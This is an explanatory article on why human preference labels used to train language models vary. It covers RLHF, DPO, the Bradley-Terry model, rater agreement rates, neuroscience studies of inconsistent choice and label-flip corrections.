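# Noise in human preference data: why people's answers vary and how AI systems should learn from them

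## How AI systems learn from human choices

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people value from the choices they make. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a joke is funny. The data come from people who read two answers to the same question and pick one. But someone who compares the same two answers again a week later may choose differently, and a colleague may have preferred the other answer all along. Researchers usually call this variation noise, and they disagree about what a learning system should do with it.

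### From one choice to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before using human choices, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, to imitate answers that contractors had written.

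Developers give a language model a prompt, such as "I just moved to a new city. How do I meet new people?", and the model writes two answers. A person, called a rater, picks one of them, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Once developers have many thousands of labels, they use them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people would tend to choose. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much the language model changes.

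OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to get many pairs, since nine answers make 36. Raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

The reward model replaces human raters entirely in that final stage of training, so the language model also learns any errors the reward model learned from inconsistent choices.

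Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), introduced a method that needs no separate reward model. For any reward, the language model that best trades reward against the penalty has a known formula, which can be solved for the reward. The reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to write it than the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can replace the reward with the log ratio and train the language model directly on the labels. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, name Llama 3 and OLMo among the projects that adopted DPO, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still describes it as the foundation of current methods. DPO and methods that train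 a separate reward model normally start from the same assumption about how people choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That assumption is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater picks answer A when the alternative is B. The scores of the two answers are $r_A$ and $r_B$; they stand for utility, the value each answer has for the person. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability, with zero mapping to 50% and large positive numbers to almost 100%. The rationality parameter β sets how consistently the rater follows the scores. At β = 0 the rater tosses a coin, and at very high β the better-scoring answer wins nearly every time. (One can derive the formula from the idea that an option's value to a person fluctuates randomly from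 moment to moment.)

Only the product of β and the score difference affects the probability. Doubling every score and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate β from the scale of the scores. In practice, reward-model training sets β to 1, which treats a careful expert and a tired rater as equally consistent. In the DPO literature, β usually refers instead to the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model.

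To fit the scores, developers look for the values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $p$ for the model's probability of A, and let $y$ be 1 if the rater picked A and 0 if the rater picked B. The probability of that one label is then $p^y(1-p)^{1-y}$. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

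$$L = -\sum \big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. For any given label, one of the two terms is zero, and since $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, each label contributes $-\ln \sigma(\beta(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}))$.

Suppose a rater would pick A 70% of the time, and let Δ be the score gap $r_A - r_B$, with β = 1. The average loss over many repetitions is $-0.7\ln\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\ln(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.7$, which is zero exactly when the model predicts 70%. The loss is therefore lowest when the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the general result that the best score gap is the log-odds of the true choice probability.

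With one label, "A", and nothing else, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as the gap $\Delta$ grows.

| Score gap | Predicted chance of A | Loss on one label "A" | Average loss if the rater picks A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.949 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 1.507 |

A score gap of 5 in favor of the chosen answer fits that single label almost perfectly. But if the person who gave the label would often choose the other answer when asked again, the gap predicts their choices much worse than a coin toss would.

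### Where false certainty comes from

The standard loss is probabilistic and does not inherently treat people's choices as certain. Given a hundred independent labels for the same pair, seventy of them "A", it settles at a score gap of about 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% probability of choosing A. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) argues roughly that the loss implicitly sets the target probability at 1 for every sample, which only an infinite score gap can reach. This is right for a single record in isolation but too strong as a description of the loss in general. The certainty comes from the way developers prepare the data, together with models flexible enough to fit each record on its own.

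The most common cause is that each pair gets only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. With three labels, all three favour the more popular answer about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a single label always looks unanimous. Typical RLHF data has one label per pair. To imitate it, *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly kept one of the four labels that MultiPref, a public dataset, has for every pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the fraction of raters who chose each side, so it excluded most of the comparisons in one dataset because only one rater had judged them.

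Majority voting has a similar effect because it records a three-to-two split the same way as a five-to-zero vote. If five raters each independently pick A 70% of the time, the majority favours A about 84% of the time. A model that fits the majority labels will then learn a gap of 1.64, nearly double the correct one.

Developers also discard comparisons where the two answers are close. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let Anthropic's raters indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, then dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equally weighted binary choices. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three ratings that agreed best, removed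 pairs where even those differed by more than two points, and left pairs with an average of zero out of reward-model training. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. There are decent reasons for such cleaning, but many of the pairs it removes should have nearly equal scores.

None of this would do much harm to a small model, which has to give similar answers similar scores, so a "B" on one pair offsets an "A" on another much like it. Fisch and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, in which every answer occurs in only one pair and has its own parameter. In that case, any model that minimises the DPO loss makes the chosen answer infinitely more likely than the rejected one, relative to the starting model, and a stronger penalty does not help. Some of these models almost never write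 the chosen answers and put nearly all their probability on text that no rater saw. The case is exaggerated, as Fisch and colleagues more or less concede, but real datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, while the models have billions of parameters.

Separate reward models seem less affected. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to the restraints that developers place on reward-model training, which stop the scores well short of infinity. DPO skips the reward model and so, they argue, loses these restraints. Bai and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They typically passed over their data only once, then checked whether the score gap predicted raters' choices at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula implies. The match was very close for reward models trained only on helpfulness data, but adding harmlessness data made the models slightly underconfident. So a network can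 recover graded probabilities from single yes-or-no labels by pooling across similar pairs. However, the data already excluded the weakest preferences, and Bai and colleagues found that calibration got worse at high scores, which is where reinforcement learning pushes the language model.

### What the word "noise" covers

Even a perfectly calibrated 70% leaves open what the other 30% consists of. It can come from three sources.

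Within-person variability means that one person gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. For example, someone might order the fish one Friday and the pasta the next, from the same menu, without changing their mind about either dish.

Disagreement between people means that they give different answers because they want different things. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's data, in which a user asks for more things to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggests shopping and craft beer. The better response depends on who is travelling.

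Systematic error pushes answers in a predictable direction. Many shoppers think a tall, thin bottle holds more than a short, wide one of the same volume, and asking more shoppers will not correct that error. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, presumably because the links looked helpful and few people clicked on them.

A single choice probability combines all of this, and researchers disagree about what the probability refers to even when they use the same formula. In the worked example above, it described one person whose answers vary. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define it as an average over people, so the randomness comes entirely from who is asked.

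Yeh and colleagues re-judged a sample of Anthropic's comparisons and tried to sort by hand the causes of disagreement in those on which their own raters agreed least. They attributed 37% to different thresholds (how bad an answer must be before it counts as unhelpful), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and 2% to mislabelling. This suggests that carelessness did not cause most of the disagreement, at least in this sample. But they had no category for people who would have answered differently on another day, so any such cases must have been counted under another cause.

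### How often raters agree

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Published agreement rates for human raters are well above 50% but well below 100%. The newest figure in the table comes from *TaP* (2025), which had people judge 300 samples and compared the result with a range of 60% to 75%.

| Data | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
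| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who supplied none, with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with raters | about 63% |
| TaP, 2025 | Raters with each other | nearly 80% |

The OpenAI figures, including the one for the earlier summaries, come from Ouyang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues report a higher number for HelpSteer3, a weighted kappa of 0.890 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they computed it after removing outlying ratings and the most disputed pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of examples, with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference. Public information is also limited. Lambert notes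 in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

An agreement rate alone doesn't show how much of the variation comes from differences between people and how much from inconsistency in each person's answers. If all pairs were alike, 73% agreement could mean that 84% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, or that every person chooses A 84% of the time. The inconsistency within a person is not negligible. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the ten people asked again after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

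### Five views of what to do

Many engineers treat an inconsistent label as an error to find and correct, or at least to keep from distorting the scores. Others treat inconsistency as information about preference strength, reasoning that people waver most when they value two options almost equally. Some researchers draw on psychology and propose modeling the decision process itself, using the time a person takes to choose as well as the choice. Researchers who worry about systematic error want to model how raters go wrong, so that a learning system can infer what a person values from a flawed choice. Others doubt that there is always a settled preference behind the label to recover, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states this doubt in its title.

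## What neuroscience finds behind inconsistent choices

How engineers should handle an inconsistent label depends partly on what caused the inconsistency. Neuroscientists and psychologists have studied this with simpler choices than raters face, often by giving one person the same choice more than once. In their review *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that people choosing between two gambles with similar average payouts reverse themselves about 25% of the time when they see the same pair again. Some of these reversals occur because people gradually come to prefer safer gambles as they repeat the choices. But in an analysis that allowed for this drift, more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent.

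Random error can enter a choice at several points between seeing the options and pressing a button. Sensory noise arises in the eyes and the early visual pathways. Computational noise arises while the brain works out what the information implies or what an option is worth. Response noise arises after the brain has decided, for instance when someone hits the wrong key.

Printed gambles involve almost no sensory noise, because the numbers are easy to read. Slips of the finger cannot explain much of the inconsistency either, since they should be as common on easy choices as on hard ones. In an easy choice described by Sanborn and colleagues, one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other offers a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is worth only £1 more on average, but it is better whatever a person's attitude to risk. In two studies, people were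 inconsistent on only 2.4% and 5.5% of choices like this. Most of the inconsistency on harder choices must therefore arise while people are weighing the options.

### Separating the stages

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, designed a task in which each kind of noise should affect choices differently. Their 63 participants saw sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, about three per second, and said which of two decks (three in another version) each sequence came from. In the two-deck version, one deck's patterns tended to tilt 45° to the left and the other's 45° to the right, but the tilts varied so widely that a single pattern was weak evidence. An ideal observer would work out how strongly each pattern favours one deck, add up these amounts and choose the deck with the larger total.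 People did better with more patterns but always fell well short of this ideal.

With computational and response noise included, the total for a sequence of $n$ patterns is

$$\text{total} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\ell_t + \varepsilon_t) + \eta$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the evidence in pattern $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random error in processing that evidence, and $\eta$ is a single random error in responding. If the errors are independent, their total variance over $n$ patterns is $n\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$. Response noise therefore adds the same variance to every trial, while computational noise adds more with each pattern. The variability of people's choices rose almost linearly with the number of patterns, which rules out response noise as the main source.

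Sensory noise also builds up from pattern to pattern, so Drugowitsch and colleagues needed another way to exclude it. They calculated that if sensory noise alone caused people's errors, people would barely be able to tell apart patterns whose tilts differed by 19° with two decks, or 23° with three. Both figures are about ten times too large for patterns like these, and they should be equal because the patterns were the same.

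In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues measured eyesight directly. On half the trials, a tone told participants to ignore the sequence and judge only the last pattern. Participants could tell apart tilts that differed by 2.4°, so their eyesight was far too precise to explain their mistakes with whole sequences. When the researchers fitted a model containing all three kinds of noise, computational noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

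Sanborn and colleagues report a similar level of computational noise in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. Sensory noise made up a larger share when viewing time was short, so the percentages depend on the task.

### Random error or a consistent mistake

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued that much apparent noise comes from brains repeating the same wrong calculation.

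Their example is a politician who receives weekly approval figures from two polling companies. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, but the politician does not know this and takes a simple average. Suppose true approval stays at 60%. The best estimate gives the larger poll nine times as much weight and varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the simple average. The simple average is a deterministic rule, but it gives the small poll too much weight, so more of that poll's sampling error ends up in the estimate.

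Beck and colleagues found the same thing in a simulated network of neurons that combined sight and sound to locate an object. The random firing of individual neurons mostly cancelled out in a large network, but adding neurons did not help if the network gave too much weight to the less reliable sense. They also argued that brains must approximate on hard problems, because the time needed for exact inference usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. They therefore expect wrong calculations to matter more as tasks become more complex. If they are right, wrong calculations should matter a good deal when people compare two essays.

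Repeating a choice helps to separate consistent mistakes from random errors, because a person who makes a consistent mistake will make it again. In their third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed participants each sequence again later without telling them. Consistent mistakes, such as giving too much weight to the most recent patterns, accounted for 33% of the shortfall from ideal choices with two decks and 37% with three. Most of the rest was random computational noise, while sensory and response noise together contributed less than 10% of the total. With two decks, the random errors lost about 29% of the information in each pattern. Inattention is an unlikely explanation because the model accounted separately for occasional random answers. Performance also stayed steady throughout, which counts against fatigue and lack of practice.

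In this task, at least, most of the shortfall did not come from a mistake that people repeated. Beck and colleagues could still be right, because a wrong calculation can also magnify small random disturbances. In one of their simulations, a badly matched visual filter made responses to slightly grainy images 54 times as variable as the best filter did. Such magnified disturbances would change people's answers on a second showing, so the repetition method would count them as random. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing separately for a wrong strategy and for imprecise execution, since a person can have either problem without the other.

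Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, used repetition to study choices about rewards. They point out that behaviour can look random only because the observer is missing a fact. Someone who avoids a favourite restaurant whenever a former partner is there behaves predictably, but will seem erratic to anyone who does not know about the former partner. Raters' choices can seem random in the same way if a reward model does not account for some feature of an answer that they care about.

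Wang and Wilson tested 80 students and analysed data from the 65 who performed clearly above chance. The students played a series of short games, each with two slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. For the first four rounds of a game, the researchers told the students which machine to play, to control exactly what each student knew. The students then chose freely, either once or six times. Several minutes later, the same four opening rounds came up again with the same payouts.

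If a student picks the worse-looking machine purely at random with probability $p$, the two answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. If the student is following a hidden rule about the payouts, the two answers will never differ. The students' actual rate of inconsistency was between 0 and $2p(1-p)$.

To measure the two components, Wang and Wilson fitted a model with two noise terms, one that stays the same whenever a game is repeated and one that changes each time. The repeating term accounted for 14% of the noise variance (95% interval 5% to 29%), which leaves up to 86% for random noise. They treat the 14% as a minimum. In tests on simulated data, their method underestimated the repeating term by about a third, and the "random" share also includes anything predictable that differed between the two occasions, such as where the student was looking or what had happened in the previous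 game.

The 14% is not directly comparable with the third that Drugowitsch and colleagues found, because they counted every consistent departure from ideal choices. Wang and Wilson's model first accounted for two consistent habits, a preference for the less familiar machine and a preference for one side of the screen, and then divided up what was left.

The formula $2p(1-p)$ can also be applied to preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult and random noise were the only cause of inconsistency, this would mean that people favour one answer 80% of the time.

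### Fluctuations in what an option is worth

Researchers can't check a preference against a right answer, as they can when someone chooses between decks, so they look for choices that contradict each other. Glimcher (2022) describes someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. They would pay a cent to swap a pear for an orange, another cent to swap the orange for an apple, and presumably a third to get the pear back.

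In *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such contradictions in the brain. They used functional MRI, which detects the changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, and analysed data from 33 of the 38 people they recruited. On each of 108 trials, a participant saw a sloping line on a graph and picked a point on it. Each point represented two amounts of tokens, which the participant had an equal chance of receiving. The point (11, 72), for example, meant either 11 or 72 tokens, each worth about $1.50. The slope of the line changed from trial to trial and set how much a participant had to reduce one amount to increase the other. At the end, the experimenters paid out one randomly selected trial.

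Choosing a bundle implies that the person likes it at least as much as anything else they could have had. People contradict themselves if they pick bundle A when B is available, then later pick B when A would have cost less. Every participant contradicted themselves, between 1 and 2,873 times. The median was 59, compared with about 4,570 for simulated people who chose at random.

Earlier measures gave each person a single inconsistency score, so researchers could not match it to brain activity on particular trials. Kurtz-David and colleagues scored each choice instead. They described each participant's preferences with a utility function that had two adjustable numbers, one for attitude to risk and one for how heavily the person weighed the worse outcome. For each choice, they calculated how much of the budget the person had wasted according to that function. If someone spent a budget of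 100 on a bundle, and an equally good one would have cost 95, the waste was 5%.

They squared the waste on each trial, averaged across trials, and chose the two numbers that made the result as small as possible. Call this smallest value $I(D)$, where $D$ is the full set of choices. They then removed one trial, repeated the whole calculation and took the difference:

$$\text{score}_i = I(D) - I(D_{-i})$$

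A high score means that choice $i$ fits badly with everything else the person chose.

The scanner signal rose with this score in the medial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lie near the midline towards the front of the brain. A more targeted analysis found the same in the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. The signal in these areas also rose with the value of the chosen bundle. In 24 of the 33 participants, at least one of the areas contained a region that tracked both, although the statistical threshold for individuals was lenient. There was no relationship in the primary visual cortex or the ventral striatum. The ventral striatum result is harder to explain, because that area usually tracks value too.

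Kurtz-David and colleagues then tested some other explanations. Participants moved a cursor to a marked spot on the line, to measure their precision with the trackball, and to a given pair of numbers, to measure how well they read the graph. Neither kind of imprecision was significantly correlated with a person's overall inconsistency ($r$ = 0.14 and 0.11), though with so few people only a fairly strong correlation would have been significant. Harder choices were more inconsistent, but difficulty explained only about 1% of the variation in the scores, and the main brain results held after controlling for it.

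It may seem odd that an area involved in valuing things should be more active when someone chooses badly. Kurtz-David and colleagues explain it with a neural random utility model, in which the value of option $i$ at a given moment is

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + e_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the option's usual value to the person, and $e_i$ is a random fluctuation. The person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. Suppose A is usually worth 4 and B is usually worth 2. The person picks B only when its fluctuation exceeds A's by more than 2, so B's fluctuation tends to be large when B is chosen. A worse option would need an even larger upward fluctuation. The brain analysis controlled for the chosen bundle's usual value, so if the scanner signal follows value at the moment of choice, the remaining signal should be higher on more inconsistent trials.

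They assumed that the fluctuations have a long tail of high values, as recordings of neural activity often do. In simulations based on each participant's choices, the fluctuations correlated with inconsistency for all 33 participants, with coefficients between about 0.05 and 0.17. This is more a check on the model's logic than independent evidence, because a poor bundle can be chosen in the simulation only if its fluctuation is large enough.

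One of the distributions they used, the Gumbel distribution, leads directly to the Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two independent Gumbel fluctuations of scale $s$ follows a logistic distribution, so

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right)$$

The rationality parameter β is then $1/s$, so larger fluctuations in value mean a lower β. In the example with values of 4 and 2, someone with $s = 1$ picks B 12% of the time, and someone with $s = 2$ picks it 27% of the time.

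The evidence that these fluctuations occur in the brain's value areas has some weak points. The scores assume a particular form of utility function. A different form produced similar results, but scores that assumed no particular form showed no related brain activity, probably because nearly three quarters of the trials scored zero. Kurtz-David and colleagues also accept that shifts in attention or strategy could cause the fluctuations. The response stage may play some part after all. In *Pre-acquired Functional Connectivity Predicts Choice Inconsistency*, Madar, Kurtz-David and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies had linked inconsistent choices to activity in motor networks as well as value networks.

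### When the value areas are damaged

Studying people with brain damage can show whether a brain area affects how consistent choices are, which correlations from brain scans cannot. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tested 13 people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the medial prefrontal area that tracked value in the scanner. The comparison groups were 10 people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Everyone chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles, and saw each of the ten pairs per category 15 times.

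Previous studies had found that people with this damage more often make circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. That could mean that they have no coherent ranking. It could also mean that they have a coherent ranking at any given moment, but that it keeps changing. If the ranking only changes, the choice probabilities have to satisfy

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$$

for every three items. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, for example, must pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

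None of the 13 people significantly violated this condition in any category. The few who did were healthy people and one person with damage elsewhere. The test is fairly easy to pass for someone with very noisy choices, since a person who tossed a coin every time would also satisfy the condition. But these people were not choosing at random, and some made the same choice all 15 times on several pairs.

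But their preferences were less stable. Yu and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model (DDM), in which noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a choice, and found a noise level of 0.12 in people with ventromedial damage, compared with 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. No other part of the model differed significantly between the groups. Circular choices were less specific to ventromedial damage. They made up about 10% of choices in people with that damage and 6% in healthy people, but also 9% in people with other frontal damage.

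Experiments on mice support the same conclusion. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, researchers temporarily switched off a frontal area while mice chose between juices. How much the mice valued one juice relative to another changed erratically, and their choices became more variable. So healthy value areas seem to keep preferences steady, though not perfectly.

*A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex* uses brain activity to estimate how uncertain the value of an option was. Greater uncertainty predicted less stable preferences and lower confidence, which suggests that people are partly aware of it. But people may be less aware of noise that arises when they combine many pieces of information. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, had people judge the average tilt of a group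 of patterns, and argue that the participants failed to allow for this kind of noise. If the same is true of raters, they may feel sure of a choice that they would not repeat.

### Noise that changes over time

Most models of choice assume that a person is equally noisy throughout a session. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) show a clear counterexample in *Dynamic noise estimation*. One participant, choosing between three options, did well for hundreds of trials, but around trial 350 dropped to one correct answer in three, the rate expected from guessing.

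Researchers usually account for lapses by assuming that a person guesses on a fixed share of trials. Li and colleagues assume instead that a person switches between an engaged state and a random one, and tends to stay in each for a while. Their method uses the sequence of choices to estimate the probability that the person is engaged on each trial. In simulations with long lapses, the fixed-share model spread the guessing over the whole session, so it underestimated people's performance when they were engaged and overestimated it when they were not.

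The benefit on real data was modest. Li and colleagues tried their method on four published datasets from humans and animals, and it clearly improved the fit on two of them. The fit measure improved by between 0.16% and 1.21% for the typical individual, although the improvement was very large for a few. Long lapses seem to be rare in these experiments, where participants know someone is studying them. In two of the datasets, allowing for lapses also raised the estimated inverse temperature, a parameter that plays the same role as β, because the constant-noise model had treated some inattention as a general lack of consistency.

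Preferences can also change while attention stays constant. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* points out that how much a person values something depends on their desires and priorities at the time, so some apparent randomness may be real changes in value between decisions. Sanborn and colleagues add that errors in people's estimates tend to resemble the ones just before them. Either effect would make the labels from one sitting less independent than the standard loss assumes.

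Some variability may be useful. A visitor who is leaving town tomorrow should probably go back to a restaurant they know they like, but someone staying for a month has good reason to try others. Similarly, when Wang and Wilson's students had six free choices left instead of one, they more often began with the machine that had paid less so far, and they were less likely to make the same choice when the game came up again.

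The repeating and random parts of the noise grew by about the same proportion, and Wang and Wilson suggest a simple reason. Let $\Delta R$ be the difference in average payout between the machines, and let β be the weight that a student gives to it. Leaving out the model's other terms, the student picks the right-hand machine when

$$\beta\,\Delta R + n_{\text{det}} + n_{\text{ran}} > 0$$

where $n_{\text{det}}$ is the noise that repeats and $n_{\text{ran}}$ is the noise that does not. Dividing by β leaves the choice unchanged and turns the noise into $(n_{\text{det}} + n_{\text{ran}})/\beta$. Caring half as much about the payouts therefore has the same effect as doubling both kinds of noise. On this reading, the students were no noisier when they had more choices left, but paid less attention to what each machine had already paid.

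Raters have less reason to explore, since picking an answer usually teaches them nothing more about it. But Sanborn and colleagues suggest randomness may also help people think. They propose that the brain uses it to try out different interpretations of a situation, because considering them all would take too long. If so, even a careful, well-paid rater would sometimes answer the same question differently the second time.

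### Why a constant β is an approximation

Participants in these experiments spent seconds on tilted patterns, lotteries or chocolate bars, and often chose something they might actually receive. A rater comparing two long answers may spend several minutes reading, follow written guidelines and never use either answer. Longer texts could make choices noisier, because there is more to weigh up, or less noisy, because the rater can go back and check. The percentages above should therefore not be applied directly to preference labels. The general finding that noise depends on the choice, the person and the moment is more likely to carry over.

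The Bradley-Terry model predicts less consistent choices when the scores are close, but the experiments suggest that consistency also depends on what a person has to weigh up. Suppose that in one pair, the second answer is a copy of the first with a single mistake corrected, while in another pair, one answer is more accurate and the other is clearer. If the score gap is the same in both pairs, a model with a single β predicts the same consistency for both. Raters would probably be more consistent on the first pair, though, much as people rarely waver when one gamble is better in every respect.

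It also ignores differences between raters, which could be large if raters vary as much as Kurtz-David and colleagues' participants did. Estimating a separate β for each rater would help, but would not account for changes in a rater's attention over an afternoon.

Lapses are a particular problem because they do not simply lower β. Suppose a rater guesses on 10% of pairs and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. The rater then picks the better answer with probability $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$, where Δ is the true score gap.

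| True score gap | Chance of picking the better answer without lapses | With 10% guessing | Gap that a model with β = 1 would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.8 |

Guessing shrinks the small gap by about a tenth and the large one by almost half. Changing β rescales every gap by the same factor, so no single value of β can correct both.

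## The view that inconsistent labels are errors to correct

Engineers who try to correct inconsistent labels assume that one answer in each pair is better and that raters sometimes record the wrong one. Anthropic's data contains some clear examples of such mistakes. In one, a user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks what else to try. The rater preferred an answer that suggested board games again to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

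This view is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to explain the mistakes. Tiredness, a misread question and a slip of the mouse all result in a wrong label. If engineers know how often this happens, they can calculate how much it distorts the recorded choices and correct for it without a theory of how people decide.

### The flip model

Let Δ be the score gap between answers A and B, and let the flip rate ε be the probability that a label ends up reversed. A dataset can record a choice of A in two ways. Either the rater's true choice was A and nothing went wrong, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, or the true choice was B and the label flipped, which has probability $\varepsilon\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Adding the two gives

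$$P(\text{observed } A) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.2, this probability stays between 20% and 80% however large the score gap is. At ε = 0.5, the labels carry no information. A rater's true choice can also vary when two answers are close, but $\sigma(\Delta)$ already accounts for that, so the flip rate covers only the mistakes that the score gap cannot explain.

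Christiano, Leike and colleagues used a version of this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random. Random responses are right half the time, so the flip rate is 5%, which gives the same formula as for the rater above who guesses on a tenth of pairs. They reasoned that people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts almost none.

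### Undoing the flips

Christiano and colleagues put the flip formula into the model's predictions. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the loss instead, using an idea from research on classifiers that learn from mislabelled examples. Write $\ell(y)$ for the ordinary loss on a label $y$, and $\ell(\text{not } y)$ for the loss if that label were reversed. The corrected loss is

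$$\hat\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{not } y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the true label is $y$. The dataset records $y$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{not } y)}{1-2\varepsilon} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{not } y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

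The two $\ell(\text{not } y)$ terms cancel, leaving $\ell(y)$ multiplied by $\big((1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which equals 1. So on average, the corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

With ε = 0.2, the formula becomes $(4\,\ell(y) - \ell(\text{not } y))/3$. If a model gives A a 70% chance on a pair whose true label is A, the ordinary loss is 0.357 for "A" and 1.204 for "B". The corrected loss is 0.074 if the dataset records "A" and 1.486 if it records "B". Weighting these by their probabilities, 80% and 20%, gives 0.357, the ordinary loss for the true label.

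The correction removes the bias, but each label still carries less information as the flip rate rises. Under some simplifying assumptions about the language model, Chowdhury and colleagues show that the corrected method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO would need with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Their theory also assumes the flip rate is known, while in practice they tune it.

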